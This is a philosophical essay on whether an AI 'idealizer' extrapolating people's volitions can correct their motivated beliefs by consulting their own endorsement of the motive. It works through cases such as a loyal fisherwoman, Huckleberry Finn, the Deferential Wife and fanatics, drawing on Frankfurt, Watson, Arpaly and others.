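The regress is about authority, and someone could dismiss it by stipulating that a person's considered second-order attitudes are final. The criterion would still have a problem, because those attitudes usually depend on factual beliefs, some of which may be motivated too. The mother may approve of her love's influence because she thinks a mother can always tell when her son is lying. The idealizer then has to decide whether to correct that belief before accepting her approval.

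Yudkowsky faces this problem with Fred, though he does not call it a problem. Fred acquired his wish to be free of hatred along with the myth about celestial beings of pure energy, and the idealizer checks that he would keep the wish if he stopped believing the myth. It therefore corrects one belief to test the attitude that determines which other beliefs it may correct.

This is a sensible test, and Fred could have failed it. Suppose he objected to hatred only because he believed that haters cannot turn into pure energy. Once he learned the truth, he would no longer disavow his hatred of Steve, and the idealizer would have to leave in place his false belief that Steve hurts people. The idealizer could therefore correct the belief about Steve only if it did so before correcting the belief about celestial beings.

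But nobody asked Fred whether the idealizer could correct the myth. Yudkowsky calls it part of the worldview of the islands where Fred lives, so perhaps Fred picked it up from his neighbours. In that case it is an ordinary mistake, and the criterion lets the idealizer correct it. If Fred believes the myth because he longs to become better, it is a motivated belief, and he would probably be proud of the longing. Under the criterion, the idealizer then could not correct the myth. It could not find out whether Fred would still wish to be free of hatred if he knew the truth, so it would have to accept or reject his disavowal of hatred without the check that made it convincing.

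### A model with two outcomes

Sometimes the belief that supports the endorsement is the one the idealizer wants to correct. Suppose Nora lives in a fishing town. Marine biologists report that the cod are disappearing and recommend a lower catch limit. The biologists are honest, but Nora's neighbours say they take bribes from the big industrial fleets, and she believes this out of loyalty to the town. She asks her representative to vote against the limit.

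The representative, acting as idealizer, asks Nora whether she wants loyalty to guide whom she trusts. She says yes, because she thinks the experts are corrupt and her neighbours are the only people likely to tell her the truth. If she thought the biologists were honest, she would say no, and would be embarrassed that loyalty had decided a question about fish. So she endorses loyalty as a guide to trust exactly when she believes the experts are corrupt. She can be in four states.

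| What Nora believes about the experts | Her view of loyalty as a guide | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | Endorses it | Nothing changes. Loyalty supports the belief, and the belief supports her endorsement. |
| Corrupt | Disavows it | If her belief changes first, she ends up thinking the experts honest. If her view of loyalty changes first, she endorses it again. |
| Honest | Endorses it | If her view of loyalty changes first, she disavows it. If she asks her neighbours first, she goes back to thinking the experts corrupt. |
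| Honest | Disavows it | Nothing changes. She has no reason to rely on loyalty and nothing else that suggests corruption. |

The first and last states are stable, and the other two lead to one or the other. An idealizer that asks Nora before correcting her finds her in the first state, where she endorses loyalty, so it has to leave her belief alone. One that corrects her first finds her in the last state, where she disavows loyalty, and concludes that it was entitled to correct her. Nora's verdict agrees with what each idealizer did, but the two idealizers would cast opposite votes on the catch limit.

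The result does not depend on Nora being completely certain or on loyalty having complete control. Suppose the evidence alone would make her 10% confident that the experts are corrupt, and her neighbours' word alone would make her 90% confident. If *w* is the weight she gives to loyalty, between 0 and 1, her confidence *c* is

*c* = (1 − *w*) × 0.10 + *w* × 0.90.

Suppose she sets *w* at 0.75 when her confidence is above 50%, because loyalty then seems a good guide, and at 0.25 otherwise. The higher weight gives her a confidence of 70% and the lower weight gives her 30%, so she keeps whichever weight she starts with. If the representative shows her a survey of the cod stocks that lowers her confidence from 70% to 55%, she still trusts her neighbours more than the experts and soon drifts back to 70%. If the survey lowers it to 45%, she relies on her neighbours less, and her confidence falls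 to 30% without further evidence.

The problem disappears if Nora never gives loyalty a weight above 0.4, even when she endorses it. Her confidence would then settle at 42% at most, which is below one half, so she would stop endorsing loyalty and end up at 30% wherever she started. In this example, both outcomes are possible only if loyalty, when endorsed, outweighs all the other evidence. Many motivated beliefs are probably weaker than that, given the limits on wishful belief that Kunda described.

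Yudkowsky noticed a similar possibility on a larger scale. An AI that extrapolates people's volitions needs a starting definition of volition, which it can use to find out what definition people would prefer. He writes that different starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", end states that each look best by their own standard. He would not mind which one the AI reached, as long as it was a good place for people to live. Nora's representative can't be indifferent, because he has to vote. He could choose the outcome he thinks is better for the town, but the criterion was supposed to let him vote without relying on his own values.

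The representative might prefer to say that Nora has no settled verdict. Yudkowsky recommends something like this for an AI. If its extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing. But under the endorsement criterion, a belief is not corrected without a verdict, so if the representative declared the question open, he would leave Nora's belief in place and vote as if she had endorsed it.

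### Deciding that no question remains

Frankfurt recognized the regress in his 1971 essay, which is included in Watson's anthology, and replied to it there. He admits that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from refusing to identify with any desire until a higher one approves of it. But he thinks a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. Suppose someone wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If he is asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Frankfurt thinks it matters little whether we say that the commitment implies endless further approvals or makes further questions pointless.

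Watson found the appeal to decisive commitment either lame or a change of subject. If a decisive commitment just means that the person refuses to go higher, stopping there is arbitrary. If it means more, the commitment itself makes a desire the person's own, and people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. The violinist could commit himself to judging his colleague fairly without forming any desire about his desires, so the hierarchy would no longer explain anything.

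Frankfurt gave a better answer in his 1987 essay "Identification and Wholeheartedness". He compared the decisive person to someone checking a sum, who could always check again but may reasonably stop once he is confident that he would get the same answer. On this account stopping is not arbitrary, because the person has reason to think that the next question would change nothing.

Fred's wish to be free of hatred seems to meet this standard. He may never have wondered whether he wants to want it, but the idealizer has looked further and found that the wish lasts. Stopping here is harmless, because although one could question Fred's wishes endlessly, just as one could endlessly recheck a sum, nobody needs to.

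Nora might be just as confident as Fred that no further question would change her mind. She would be right about questions that leave her belief alone, since she would still think the biologists were corrupt and so would stand by her loyalty each time someone asked. But an accurate inquiry into the biologists would reverse her verdict. Her problem is a vicious circle rather than an endless regress, which would need more than her two attitudes. The representative wants her verdict in order to decide what to do about her belief, but her belief produces the verdict. Frankfurt's 1987 test could expose the circle if someone checked whether her confidence was justified, but checking means finding out what she would think if she knew the truth about the biologists.

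Greenspan reads Frankfurt's idea of wholeheartedness as originally a way to stop the regress, and she describes how easily people can become wholehearted for bad reasons. She used to smoke and had failed several times to quit because she could not concentrate on writing a paper without cigarettes. She imagines ending the conflict by deciding, before she starts the paper, that she is a smoker by temperament and needs to smoke while she writes. Nothing in her would then oppose the habit, but only because she had stopped thinking about what it did to her. An idealizer that accepted wholehearted verdicts without checking the facts behind them would reward this kind of self-delusion.

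### Satisfaction and preferences that support themselves

Both of Frankfurt's early answers require the person to do something, such as make a commitment or judge that inquiry is complete. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he dropped this requirement. On his new account, a person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, which just means they have no tendency to change it. This removes the regress because the absence of a tendency doesn't need to be endorsed.

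For Nora, though, satisfaction amounts to little more than stability. She has no tendency to change her view of loyalty when she is 70% confident that the experts are corrupt, and none when she is 30% confident. The account correctly implies that the two mixed states in the table would not last, but it treats the other two as equally hers.

In 1997, Keith Lehrer proposed a different way to end the series, a preference that applies to itself. A person might prefer to have the preferences they have, including this one. Similarly, a notice that all notices in a building must be in English applies to itself, so nobody needs a second notice about the language of the first. If a self-applying preference supports a person's other preferences and itself, they don't need a higher one.

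A loop of this kind is not a problem as long as it contains only preferences. If the willing addict prefers to be as he is, and prefers to have that preference, he makes no claim about the world that could be false. Nora's loop, however, includes a claim about marine biologists. Her endorsement of loyalty and her belief that they are corrupt support each other, but the biologists' honesty does not depend on how well her attitudes fit together. A self-supporting preference might therefore settle whether loyalty is truly hers, but not whether she would still want to rely on it if she knew the truth about the biologists.

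### Values as a place to stand

Watson's own proposal starts from the difference between wanting something and thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no value in doing this, not even a slight value outweighed by stronger reasons against it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as belonging to a good and defensible life. Together these form the standpoint from which the person judges everything else.

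This stops the regress because people can reject some of their values only by appealing to other values. If the violinist asks whether he should care about fairness, he has to answer from what else he cares about, such as friendship or music. Someone who stepped back from all their values at once would have no basis for judging them, and Watson thinks they would lose their identity as an agent. The violinist's wish to be free of envy therefore has authority if it comes from his belief that people deserve fair judgment, but not merely because it is a second-order wish. The idealizer should look for that belief among his values before attributing the wish to vanity.

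Watson also distinguishes a person's values from the factual beliefs and probability estimates they combine with those values to judge what to do. This distinction helps with Nora's case more than any of Frankfurt's answers do. She values guidance from people who are honest and well informed, so she relies on her neighbours when she thinks the experts are corrupt and on the experts when she thinks they are honest. The representative can therefore ask her whether loyalty should decide whom she trusts if the experts are corrupt, and whether it should if they are honest. Whichever she currently believes about the experts, she answers yes to the first question and no to the second.

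The representative can now escape the circle, but only by supplying a fact. Nora endorses loyalty if he combines her conditional answers with her own belief about the experts, but disavows it if he combines them with the truth. The truth seems the better choice, since she wanted loyalty to guide her only because she thought it led her to honest people. But then he has relied on the truth about the experts to find out whether he may correct her belief about them. The criterion as stated did not permit this, because Nora as she is today stands by her loyalty.

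Conditional questions also work only if the two Noras share a value that explains their different verdicts. After twenty years of quarrels over fish, Nora may have come to value loyalty in its own right. She would then want it to shape her beliefs even if the experts were honest. The representative would get her endorsement whether he asked first or corrected first, so there would be no circle, though people may still think she is wrong to give it. The problem is worse if correcting her belief slowly changes what she values. The corrected Nora might make friends among the biologists and come to care about open inquiry for its own sake, while the uncorrected Nora cares about loyalty for its own sake. Each would have a coherent standpoint, neither would accept the other's answers to the conditional questions, and Watson's account gives no way to choose between them.

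Watson's own writing also suggests that values can't always play the role he gives them. He points out that a desire may colour a person's evaluations while it lasts, so that they sincerely judge its object worth pursuing and later regret the judgment. This is why he restricts values to what people would say in cool moments without self-deception, but an idealizer applying this restriction needs an independent way to recognise self-deception. In the introduction to the anthology, he also asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have effective second-order volitions. He raises this as a difficulty for Frankfurt's account, concerning the origin of second-order attitudes, and concedes in a footnote that it applies equally to his own essay. Nora similarly acquired many of her values from the people whose word is in dispute, although her neighbours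 are not conditioning anyone on purpose.

### Policies that last

The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that a desire gains no authority from being of a higher order. In essays from around 2000, he suggested that authority lies instead in a person's policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone might have a policy of never counting anger as a reason when disciplining a child. Such policies represent the person's own standpoint because they connect what the person does over months and years, and so help make those actions part of one life. The person must also be satisfied with the policy, which for Bratman means roughly that it does not conflict with their other policies of this kind.

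This account can separate a mood from a commitment. The violinist has no policy if he disowns his envy only on the evening after a generous review of his own playing, but he does have one if he has refused for years to repeat gossip about rivals. That policy has some claim to represent his own standpoint, whatever mixture of vanity and fairness lies behind it. The distinction would be useful to an idealizer because policies, unlike passing verdicts, leave evidence in a person's past conduct.

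Judging by policies also tends to favour the state a person is already in. Nora has trusted her neighbours about fishing all her life, and that trust organises her friendships, her work and her votes. If the representative corrects her belief, she may adopt a policy of listening to biologists, but at first that policy will organise little of her life. If the policy that organises more of her life wins, the tie between the two outcomes is broken, but for a reason unrelated to whether the biologists are honest. The test would then favour a long-standing error over a truth she has only just learned.

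A defender of policies could reply that sensible policies have conditions. Nora's policy may be to trust her neighbours as long as the experts are in someone's pay. If so, it resembles her answers to the conditional questions, and the representative again needs to know whether the experts are in someone's pay before he can say what her policy implies.

### What would survive reflection

Smithies answers Kornblith's regress without naming a last level. He agrees that a belief can be justified without anyone reflecting on it, and that small children and animals have justified beliefs although they cannot reflect. On his view, a belief is justified if it *could* survive reflection while held on the person's actual basis for it. He imagines an idealized counterpart who has the same evidence as the person and unlimited ability to reflect. The belief is justified if it would withstand any finite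 amount of reflection by this counterpart. Some belief always remains unexamined, as Kornblith says, but for Smithies this is harmless because the unexamined belief only has to be one that would survive such reflection.

One can adapt this to endorsement. The violinist's wish to be free of envy would count if he would keep it through any amount of further questioning, whether or not anyone asks the questions. The fourth step of the regress then fails, because the wish does not need another attitude to back it up.

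Smithies accepts Kornblith's evidence that people often reflect badly, so he appeals to a counterpart who reflects in an ideally rational way. Ordinary questioning would not help with Nora, because her endorsement survives any number of questions that leave her belief alone. An ideally rational Nora with the same evidence, however, would not give her neighbours' word extra weight out of loyalty. She would become less confident that the experts are corrupt, lose her reason for relying on loyalty, and reach the second outcome from either starting point.

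This breaks the circle, but Smithies acknowledges that it makes his idealization normative, because it depends on what counts as reflecting well. He thinks this is acceptable for his purpose of explaining how justification and reflection are related. He contrasts it with the work of Christine Korsgaard, who argued that reasons are whatever survives reflection and hoped this would explain where norms come from. She can't build norms into the reflection without assuming what she wants to explain. The endorsement criterion faces a similar problem. The idealizer consults the reflecting Nora to find out whether loyalty may influence her belief, but defining good reflection as reflection in which loyalty carries no more weight than the evidence warrants would already settle that question.

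The idealizer assumes less than it may seem, because the norms in question are about evidence. The idealizer has to assume that neighbours' gossip is weaker evidence than a good survey of the cod stocks, but needs no opinion on whether loyalty is a virtue. Even ideal reflection on Nora's own evidence would not correct her belief if that evidence were bad enough. Smithies points out that someone systematically deceived by a demon could reflect perfectly and still be wrong about almost everything. If the only surveys Nora had ever seen were forgeries by her neighbours, her ideal counterpart might well agree that the experts were corrupt. In that case, though, her belief would owe more to misleading evidence than to loyalty, and the idealizer could correct it as an ordinary mistake.

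### Other people

So far Nora has reflected alone, or with a representative who only asks questions. Ambardekar argues that Kornblith's empirical evidence counts, at most, against this solitary kind of reflection. People are poor at finding objections to their own beliefs and much better at finding objections to other people's. Trouche and colleagues showed participants their own earlier arguments as if they were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to do so when the arguments were invalid.

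Groups can make use of this difference. Ambardekar reports that in the laboratory, 83% of people working alone get at least one of three well-known trick questions wrong, while nobody in a group of three or more gets any wrong. This remarkably clean result comes from a popular book on how people change their minds, but he also cites academic studies in which groups did better on a difficult logic puzzle. Usually one member sees the answer and convinces the others. In some studies, the group reached the answer even though no single member had all of it.

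This replies to the claim that reflection is unreliable, but it does not stop the regress. If the violinist's friends tell him that his wish to be free of envy is admirable, he still has to decide whether to care what they think. But in conversation, another person can show Nora evidence she would never have looked for, and keep pressing it when she would have changed the subject. The other proposals could do this only with an idealizer who already knew the truth. A representative could also borrow the trick from the experiment and show Nora her own argument as if it came from the industrial fleets, whose crews also say they trust only each other because the inspectors are corrupt. She might spot the weakness immediately.

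Nobody can prove an answer about fish stocks on a sheet of paper, as they could with a trick question in arithmetic. Ambardekar concedes that on emotionally charged subjects, people sometimes become more entrenched when contradicted. He thinks moderate differences of outlook may work best, since people who disagree deeply tend to see one another as irrational or immoral. Like-minded groups, on the other hand, often grow more extreme as they talk. He reports evidence that this is less common than many people fear, including an estimate that only 8% of online adults in Britain are at risk of living in an echo chamber, where they would hear mostly one ideology.

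Nora may be one of the unlucky few. If she discusses the catch limit in the harbour café, everyone will agree with her. If a biologist comes to the town hall, she will dismiss whatever he says because she thinks he takes bribes; her belief is about who is worth listening to. The person most likely to change her mind is a neighbour who has been out on the survey boat and come back unsure.

An idealizer that works with a model of Nora has to choose whom the model talks to. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate who someone would become by deciding "alone in a padded cell", and his formula has people growing up farther together. He also thought people's extrapolated volition might exclude some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But Nora's view of which influences to include depends on who she thinks is corrupt. She will probably endorse her loyalty if the idealizer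 surrounds her with people from the harbour café, but probably not if it gives her a few seasons on the survey boat.

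## Endorsed bad motives and disavowed good ones

Suppose the idealizer obtains a stable verdict that needs no further endorsement. The criterion treats this verdict as final because it assumes that when people's considered judgment conflicts with one of their motives, the judgment shows what they really want. This is easy to accept in Fred's case because he disavows hatred and most readers agree with him, but it is harder when someone disavows kindness, or approves of servility or hatred.

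### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach free territory, Jim says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or have someone steal the children if their owner won't sell. Huck is horrified. He grew up in Missouri before the Civil War and thinks that helping a slave escape is theft. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He goes back ashamed that he lacked "the spunk of a rabbit".

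In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) points out that all of Huck's reasons favour giving Jim up, and only his feelings oppose it. Jim's words make Huck feel sick, and he fails to do what he sincerely thinks is right, without ever deciding that friendship outweighs property.

A similar case can involve belief. Suppose Huck has to leave all his money with Jim overnight. His fondness for Jim makes him certain that Jim won't run off with it, though nothing he could cite would justify that much certainty. When the idealizer asks whether fondness for a runaway slave should affect whom he trusts, Huck says no, because the same soft-heartedness stopped him from telling the slave hunters the truth. He has disavowed the motive, so the idealizer may correct the belief.

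An idealizer that knew Jim well would do no harm here, because Jim is trustworthy and Huck's confidence in him needs no correction. But an adviser who knew only what Huck could report would lower that confidence to fit the evidence, and might conclude that Huck would rather hide the money. Yudkowsky's formula would also exclude Huck's disowned sympathy from his volition, just as it excludes Fred's hatred, and without that sympathy Huck would want to turn Jim in. Most readers welcome only the exclusion of Fred's hatred, because they agree with Fred about hatred but not with Huck about sympathy.

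### Would more knowledge change Huck's verdict?

A defender of the criterion can reply that Huck doesn't know enough. Some of his views do depend on factual errors. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, notes that Huck's society has led him to believe that black people suffer less than white people when they lose their families. When he overhears Jim grieving for his wife and children, he decides that Jim cares just as much as a white man would, though this doesn't seem natural to him. An idealized Huck who knew many more facts like this might stop thinking of his sympathy as a weakness.

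But Clarke also gives reasons to doubt that Huck would. Huck already knows roughly what abolitionists want, and he still accepts slavery. Near the end of the book, Jim gives up his best chance of escape to stay with Huck's wounded friend Tom Sawyer, and Huck concludes that Jim must be "white inside". He makes an exception for Jim and keeps his low opinion of black people in general. Someone who reasons like this could learn a lot without changing his verdict. The idealizer could add that nobody can own another person, but Huck would reject this moral claim, and Missouri law would support him. Insisting on it would introduce the kind of standard that the criterion was meant to leave to Huck.

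The defender might instead object that Huck absorbed his principles from a slave-owning society. But that society shaped his sympathies too. Clarke points out that when Jim talks about freeing his children, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a stranger, and not for the children or their mother. If Huck's upbringing disqualifies his principles, it should also cast doubt on his feelings, unless the idealizer has already decided which of them turned out well.

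Bennett offers a better way to improve Huck's reflection. Huck thinks he must either obey the morality he was taught or give up on morality, so he gives up and resolves to do whatever is easiest at the time. He doesn't consider revising his principles in light of his sympathies. Bennett's example of someone who did is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into almost a pacifist. An idealizer could have Huck treat his feeling for Jim as a reason to doubt what he learned at home. This fits extrapolated volition well, since someone who thought better would presumably notice that a principle can be wrong. But the idealizer would have to decide how much weight feelings should have. Bennett refuses to give sympathy a "blank cheque", because a mother may have to hand her terrified child to a doctor although she can hardly bear to.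 Huck thinks that turning Jim in is also a case where he should act against his sympathy.

The result also depends on what counts as disavowal. In a later crisis, Huck writes to Jim's owner to tell her where Jim is, then tears up the letter and says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell." *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes this as a rejection of his upbringing, his society's norms, his conscience and, so he thinks, eternal happiness. He still judges that helping Jim is wicked, but he no longer seems to wish that something would stop him. An idealizer that used his moral judgment would count his sympathy as disavowed, while one that used the motive he wanted to act on might count it as endorsed. The second seems more faithful to Frankfurt's account, since second-order volitions need not be moral judgments. It would protect Huck's sympathy here, but not in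 chapter 16, where he wishes he had been stronger.

### Whether the deeper self is the unendorsed one

Some philosophers deny that Huck's judgment deserves priority. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly (2002) calls his behaviour inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing by acting against one's own better judgment. On her reading, Huck constantly sees evidence on the river that Jim is a person like himself. Jim shares his language and superstitions, and Huck is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. He responds to this evidence without thinking about it, which makes him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

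If Arpaly is right, the idealizer may misclassify a belief before it asks for a verdict. She notes that people can perceive something without realizing it, as when a husband confesses to an affair and his wife finds that she isn't surprised. Huck's trust in Jim could come from many small observations that Huck couldn't list. His belief would then rest on good evidence, but an idealizer that relied on his own account would mistake it for wishful thinking.

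*Rational Akrasia* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes Arpaly's claim that people are sometimes more rational when they act against their best judgment, because that judgment can be thoroughly irrational. According to the post, she also denies that reflective judgments have any special authority, whether they are about what to believe or what to do. If she is right, Huck's having reached his verdict by reflection gives the idealizer little reason to prefer it to the trust he condemns.

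Other philosophers place a person's real self in attitudes that the person may never have endorsed. Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, criticises Sripada's version, in which the real self consists of what someone cares about. For Sripada, people who care about something want it for its own sake and are committed to keeping that desire alive if it fades. They tend to judge the thing favourably, and their emotions depend on how it fares. They don't have to endorse caring about it, and they can be mistaken about whether they care. Sripada imagines a man with a puritanical upbringing who thinks he cares about sexual propriety but has none of these dispositions towards it.

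An idealizer could use this account instead of the endorsement criterion, protecting motivated beliefs that come from what a person cares about. The idealizer would then probably leave Huck's trust in Jim alone, but might still correct Fred's belief about Steve, since Fred hopes to lose his hatred and so isn't committed to keeping it alive. But in chapter 16 Huck thinks his sympathy is a weakness, and he might not try to revive it if it faded. A test strict enough to exclude Fred's hatred might therefore exclude Huck's sympathy too.

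It is also hard to know what someone cares about without relying on their own account. Clarke points to the last part of the novel, where Huck and Tom could easily free Jim from a locked cabin but drag out the rescue for three weeks because Tom wants an adventure. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food. When Jim bites on it and damages his teeth, Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Clarke suggests that by chapter 16, Huck has sensed only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This reading and Arpaly's explain Huck's lie to the slave hunters equally well. An idealizer could have the same difficulty with a real person and might settle on whichever hidden attitude it approved of.

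Rudy-Hiller objects to another of the view's claims, that people are responsible only for actions that express their real selves. He imagines a Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. Most people would blame this Huck, even if the betrayal expressed nothing he cared about. Rudy-Hiller concludes that praise and blame depend on the regard for others that an action shows, which need not reveal anything deep about the person. So readers may be right to admire Huck for protecting Jim, but their admiration is weak evidence about what he wants deep down.

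### The deferential wife

Unlike Huck's disavowal, which permits too much correction, an endorsement can permit too little. In a 1973 essay, Thomas Hill described a woman whom philosophers call the Deferential Wife, and Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* quotes the description at length. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job. She tends not to form interests or values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to serve him.

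Suppose she also believes she is hopeless with money. Her deference sustains this belief by leading her to remember the one bill she forgot to pay and attribute her successful investments to luck. She inherits some money and asks a solicitor to put it in her husband's name, although she would manage it better than he would. On reflection, she says that a good wife should think modestly of her own judgment. She has endorsed the motive, so an idealizer following the criterion must leave her belief in place and conclude that she wants her husband to have the money.

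Garnett argues that no prominent modern theory of the self can give the defender a guarantee that this endorsement isn't really hers. To isolate her values, he assumes that nobody coerces her and that she doesn't defer merely because her other options are worse. She may still have reflected carefully on her deference and concluded that it is her duty. Most theories identify the self by how a person's attitudes relate to one another, and almost any attitude could stand in the right relations in someone. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self. It affects Sripada's account as much as Frankfurt's, since a woman who organises her life around her husband's wishes may well meet all of Sripada's conditions for caring about them.

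More information would help the wife in Hill's example if she deferred to her husband only because she thought she was incompetent. Her deference would then rest on a false belief, much as Nora's endorsement of loyalty did. But Garnett distinguishes deferring to an expert from practical deference, which is treating another person's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are. The wife would follow her husband's taste in clothes even if hers were better, so learning that she was good with money might not change her attitude.

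The solicitor could ask more narrowly whether she wants her deference to affect what she believes about her own abilities. She might say no, because she could serve her husband better if she knew what she was good at. The idealizer could then correct her belief without questioning her marriage. But if she thinks a good wife should underestimate herself, she will say yes.

The defender could also blame her upbringing. Garnett replies that she may have acquired her values through the same kind of education and socialisation that gives other people theirs, so the process alone may not distinguish her from a woman whose parents taught her to value independence. Some philosophers, including Natalie Stoljar in a 2000 essay, therefore object to the content of her values. On their view, as Garnett describes it, she lacks autonomy because her deference rests on false values, which prevent her from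 acting on the reasons she really has. Garnett objects that having true values and governing oneself may be two different goods, and that these theorists need to explain why they are the same.

An idealizer that rejected her endorsement because subordination is wrong might have an excellent reason to correct her belief. But it would be using a standard she doesn't hold, so it would no longer be following her own judgment of her motives.

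Finally, the defender could say that the criterion describes only what she wants, not what is good for her. Garnett's view supports this distinction, since he thinks her choice of a deferential life may be fully autonomous even though that life contains less autonomy than others. But an idealizer would have trouble describing what such a woman wants. If she wants whatever her husband wants done with the inheritance, the idealizer has to work out his volition to find hers. If it then combined both spouses' wishes to make a decision for the household, it would count his twice.

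### Respecting a mistaken endorsement

Someone could admit that the wife's endorsement is mistaken and still think the idealizer should respect it. In a later printing of *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (2012) introduces the problem as a conflict. Servility seems to be a moral defect, but if submissive people sacrifice only their own interests, "it seems that we should have no right to complain". On this view, a verdict can have authority even if it is unwise. For example, a surgeon must accept a competent patient's refusal of an operation even if the patient understands little about medicine.

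*The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) may seem to support this view, because it rejects arguments by Susan Wolf and Sarah Buss that circumstances can free a deferential wife from responsibility or blame for her servility. If she is responsible for deferring, it is harder to dismiss her deference as merely a product of her upbringing. But people can be responsible for a choice without anyone else having a duty to help them carry it out.

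A person's reflective verdict can therefore matter as evidence of what they want or as a decision that is theirs to make. Huck's case weakens the claim that such a verdict is always good evidence. The appeal to respect depends on the wife's right to decide, but the verdict on her deference may come only from the idealizer's model of her. The wife herself asked for a transfer of money and may never have considered whether deference should affect what she believes about her abilities.

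Her solicitor could respect her by showing her the accounts and then following her instructions, as the surgeon explains the operation and then accepts a refusal. If she would rather not see them, he should not force her to. But this gives him no reason to assume she is bad with money when he works out what she would want if she knew more.

### The wholehearted fanatic

Hill's remark about having no right to complain applies only when people sacrifice their own interests, but a fanatic threatens other people's. Suppose a man's hatred of a minority in his town makes him believe that its members are poisoning the wells. He is proud of his hatred because he thinks it keeps him alert to dangers that his neighbours miss, and he would try to revive it if it faded. Under the criterion, the idealizer must leave his belief in place and conclude that the man wants the minority driven out.

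Bennett discusses Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to show that someone can follow monstrous principles conscientiously. In a speech to SS generals about the extermination of the Jews, Himmler praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" while carrying it out. Bennett takes him to mean that they should keep their human sympathies and act against them. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to this inner division. Like Huck, he endorsed his principles rather than his sympathies, so an idealizer that excluded disavowed motives would exclude whatever pity he had.

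It seems far-fetched to say that this pity was Himmler's deeper self and that he really wanted to spare his victims. Some people may also feel no such pity. Bennett's other example is the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who taught that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. As far as Bennett can tell, Edwards felt no conflict about this.

The defender can reply that the man who fears poisoned wells might hate less if he learned that the water was clean. But the criterion doesn't allow the idealizer to correct his belief about the wells until he disavows his hatred. Even if it did, some fanatical beliefs would survive any amount of factual information. Koonz, in *The Nazi Conscience*, quotes the political theorist Carl Schmitt, who said in 1933 that "not every being with a human face is human". She describes this belief as the bedrock of Nazi morality.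 Someone could accept every biological fact and still say it, if he used "human" only for those whose interests he thought he had to consider.

More accurate information can even make a fanatic more dangerous. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who would like to kill a woman, Tamara, and refrains only because he thinks it is wrong to kill members of his own people, and she is one. Suppose instead that she is not, and Ron believes she is because of a clerical error. No motive sustains this belief, so the idealizer may correct it without asking for his endorsement. Ron's volition would then include killing Tamara.

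An appeal to history justifies discounting the endorsements of only some fanatics. If a fanatic learned the story about the wells from propaganda, one could say that the propagandists manipulated him. But a fanatic who invented the story and came to believe it may have thought more independently than most of his neighbours. To discount his endorsement too, the idealizer would have to object to the hatred itself.

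A better defense is that the criterion only describes what fanatics want, and others must decide whether to help them. This is reasonable for the corrected Ron. He wants to kill Tamara, and anyone he asks for help should refuse for moral reasons. The defense works less well for the man who fears poisoned wells, because an account of what he would want if he knew more should not depend on a false belief about the water.

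The idealizer could ask whether the man would want the minority driven out if the wells were clean. If he would not, his false belief misleads him about how to get what he wants, as Fred's guess about the diamond did, so protecting it does not help him. If he would, the belief makes no difference to whether he wants them gone, so correcting it would not misrepresent him. His endorsement of the hatred gives the idealizer no good reason to keep the belief in either case.

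The solicitor could similarly ask the wife whether she would still give her husband the money if she knew she managed it well. He can respect her answer, even if she still defers to her husband, without preserving her low opinion of her abilities. The mother who believes in her son's innocence is a harder case, because she may value her faith in him for its own sake and not only as a guide to spending the family's savings.

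## Whether the criterion separates correcting facts from correcting motives

With both the fanatic and the deferential wife, the idealizer does better to correct the false belief without asking about the motive. This is awkward for the endorsement criterion, which was attractive because it seemed to let an idealizer correct people's facts without judging their motives. The claim that it does this could be about authority, meaning that which beliefs to correct depends on the person's own values, not the idealizer's. It could be about the target, meaning that the idealizer changes a belief and leaves the motive as it was. Or it could be about permission, meaning that whether the idealizer may correct a fact does not depend on anyone's verdict about a motive.

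### Permission to correct a fact

The claim about permission is false by the criterion's own definition, which allows a motivated belief to be corrected only after its motive has been judged.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a man who smokes because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health, and would not smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help him smoke, and leaves the question open. Under the endorsement criterion, the answer depends on where the belief came from. If he got it from an old advertisement, the idealizer corrects it and concludes that he does not want to smoke. If he believes it because he enjoys cigarettes, the idealizer has to determine whether he wants that enjoyment to influence what he believes about his health. If he does, perhaps because he would rather enjoy himself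 than worry, the idealizer leaves the belief in place and concludes that he wants to smoke.

A defender could say that this is the purpose of the criterion, since people should decide for themselves what may influence their beliefs. But then the idealizer is doing more than supplying information. It gives one smoker the facts about lung disease and withholds them from another, depending on what each thinks of their own motives. Even in the advertisement case, it first has to establish that no motive sustains the belief.

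### What the correction changes

De Font-Reaulx also offers a formula that helps to state the claim about the target precisely. The value *V* that a person places on an outcome *o* is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

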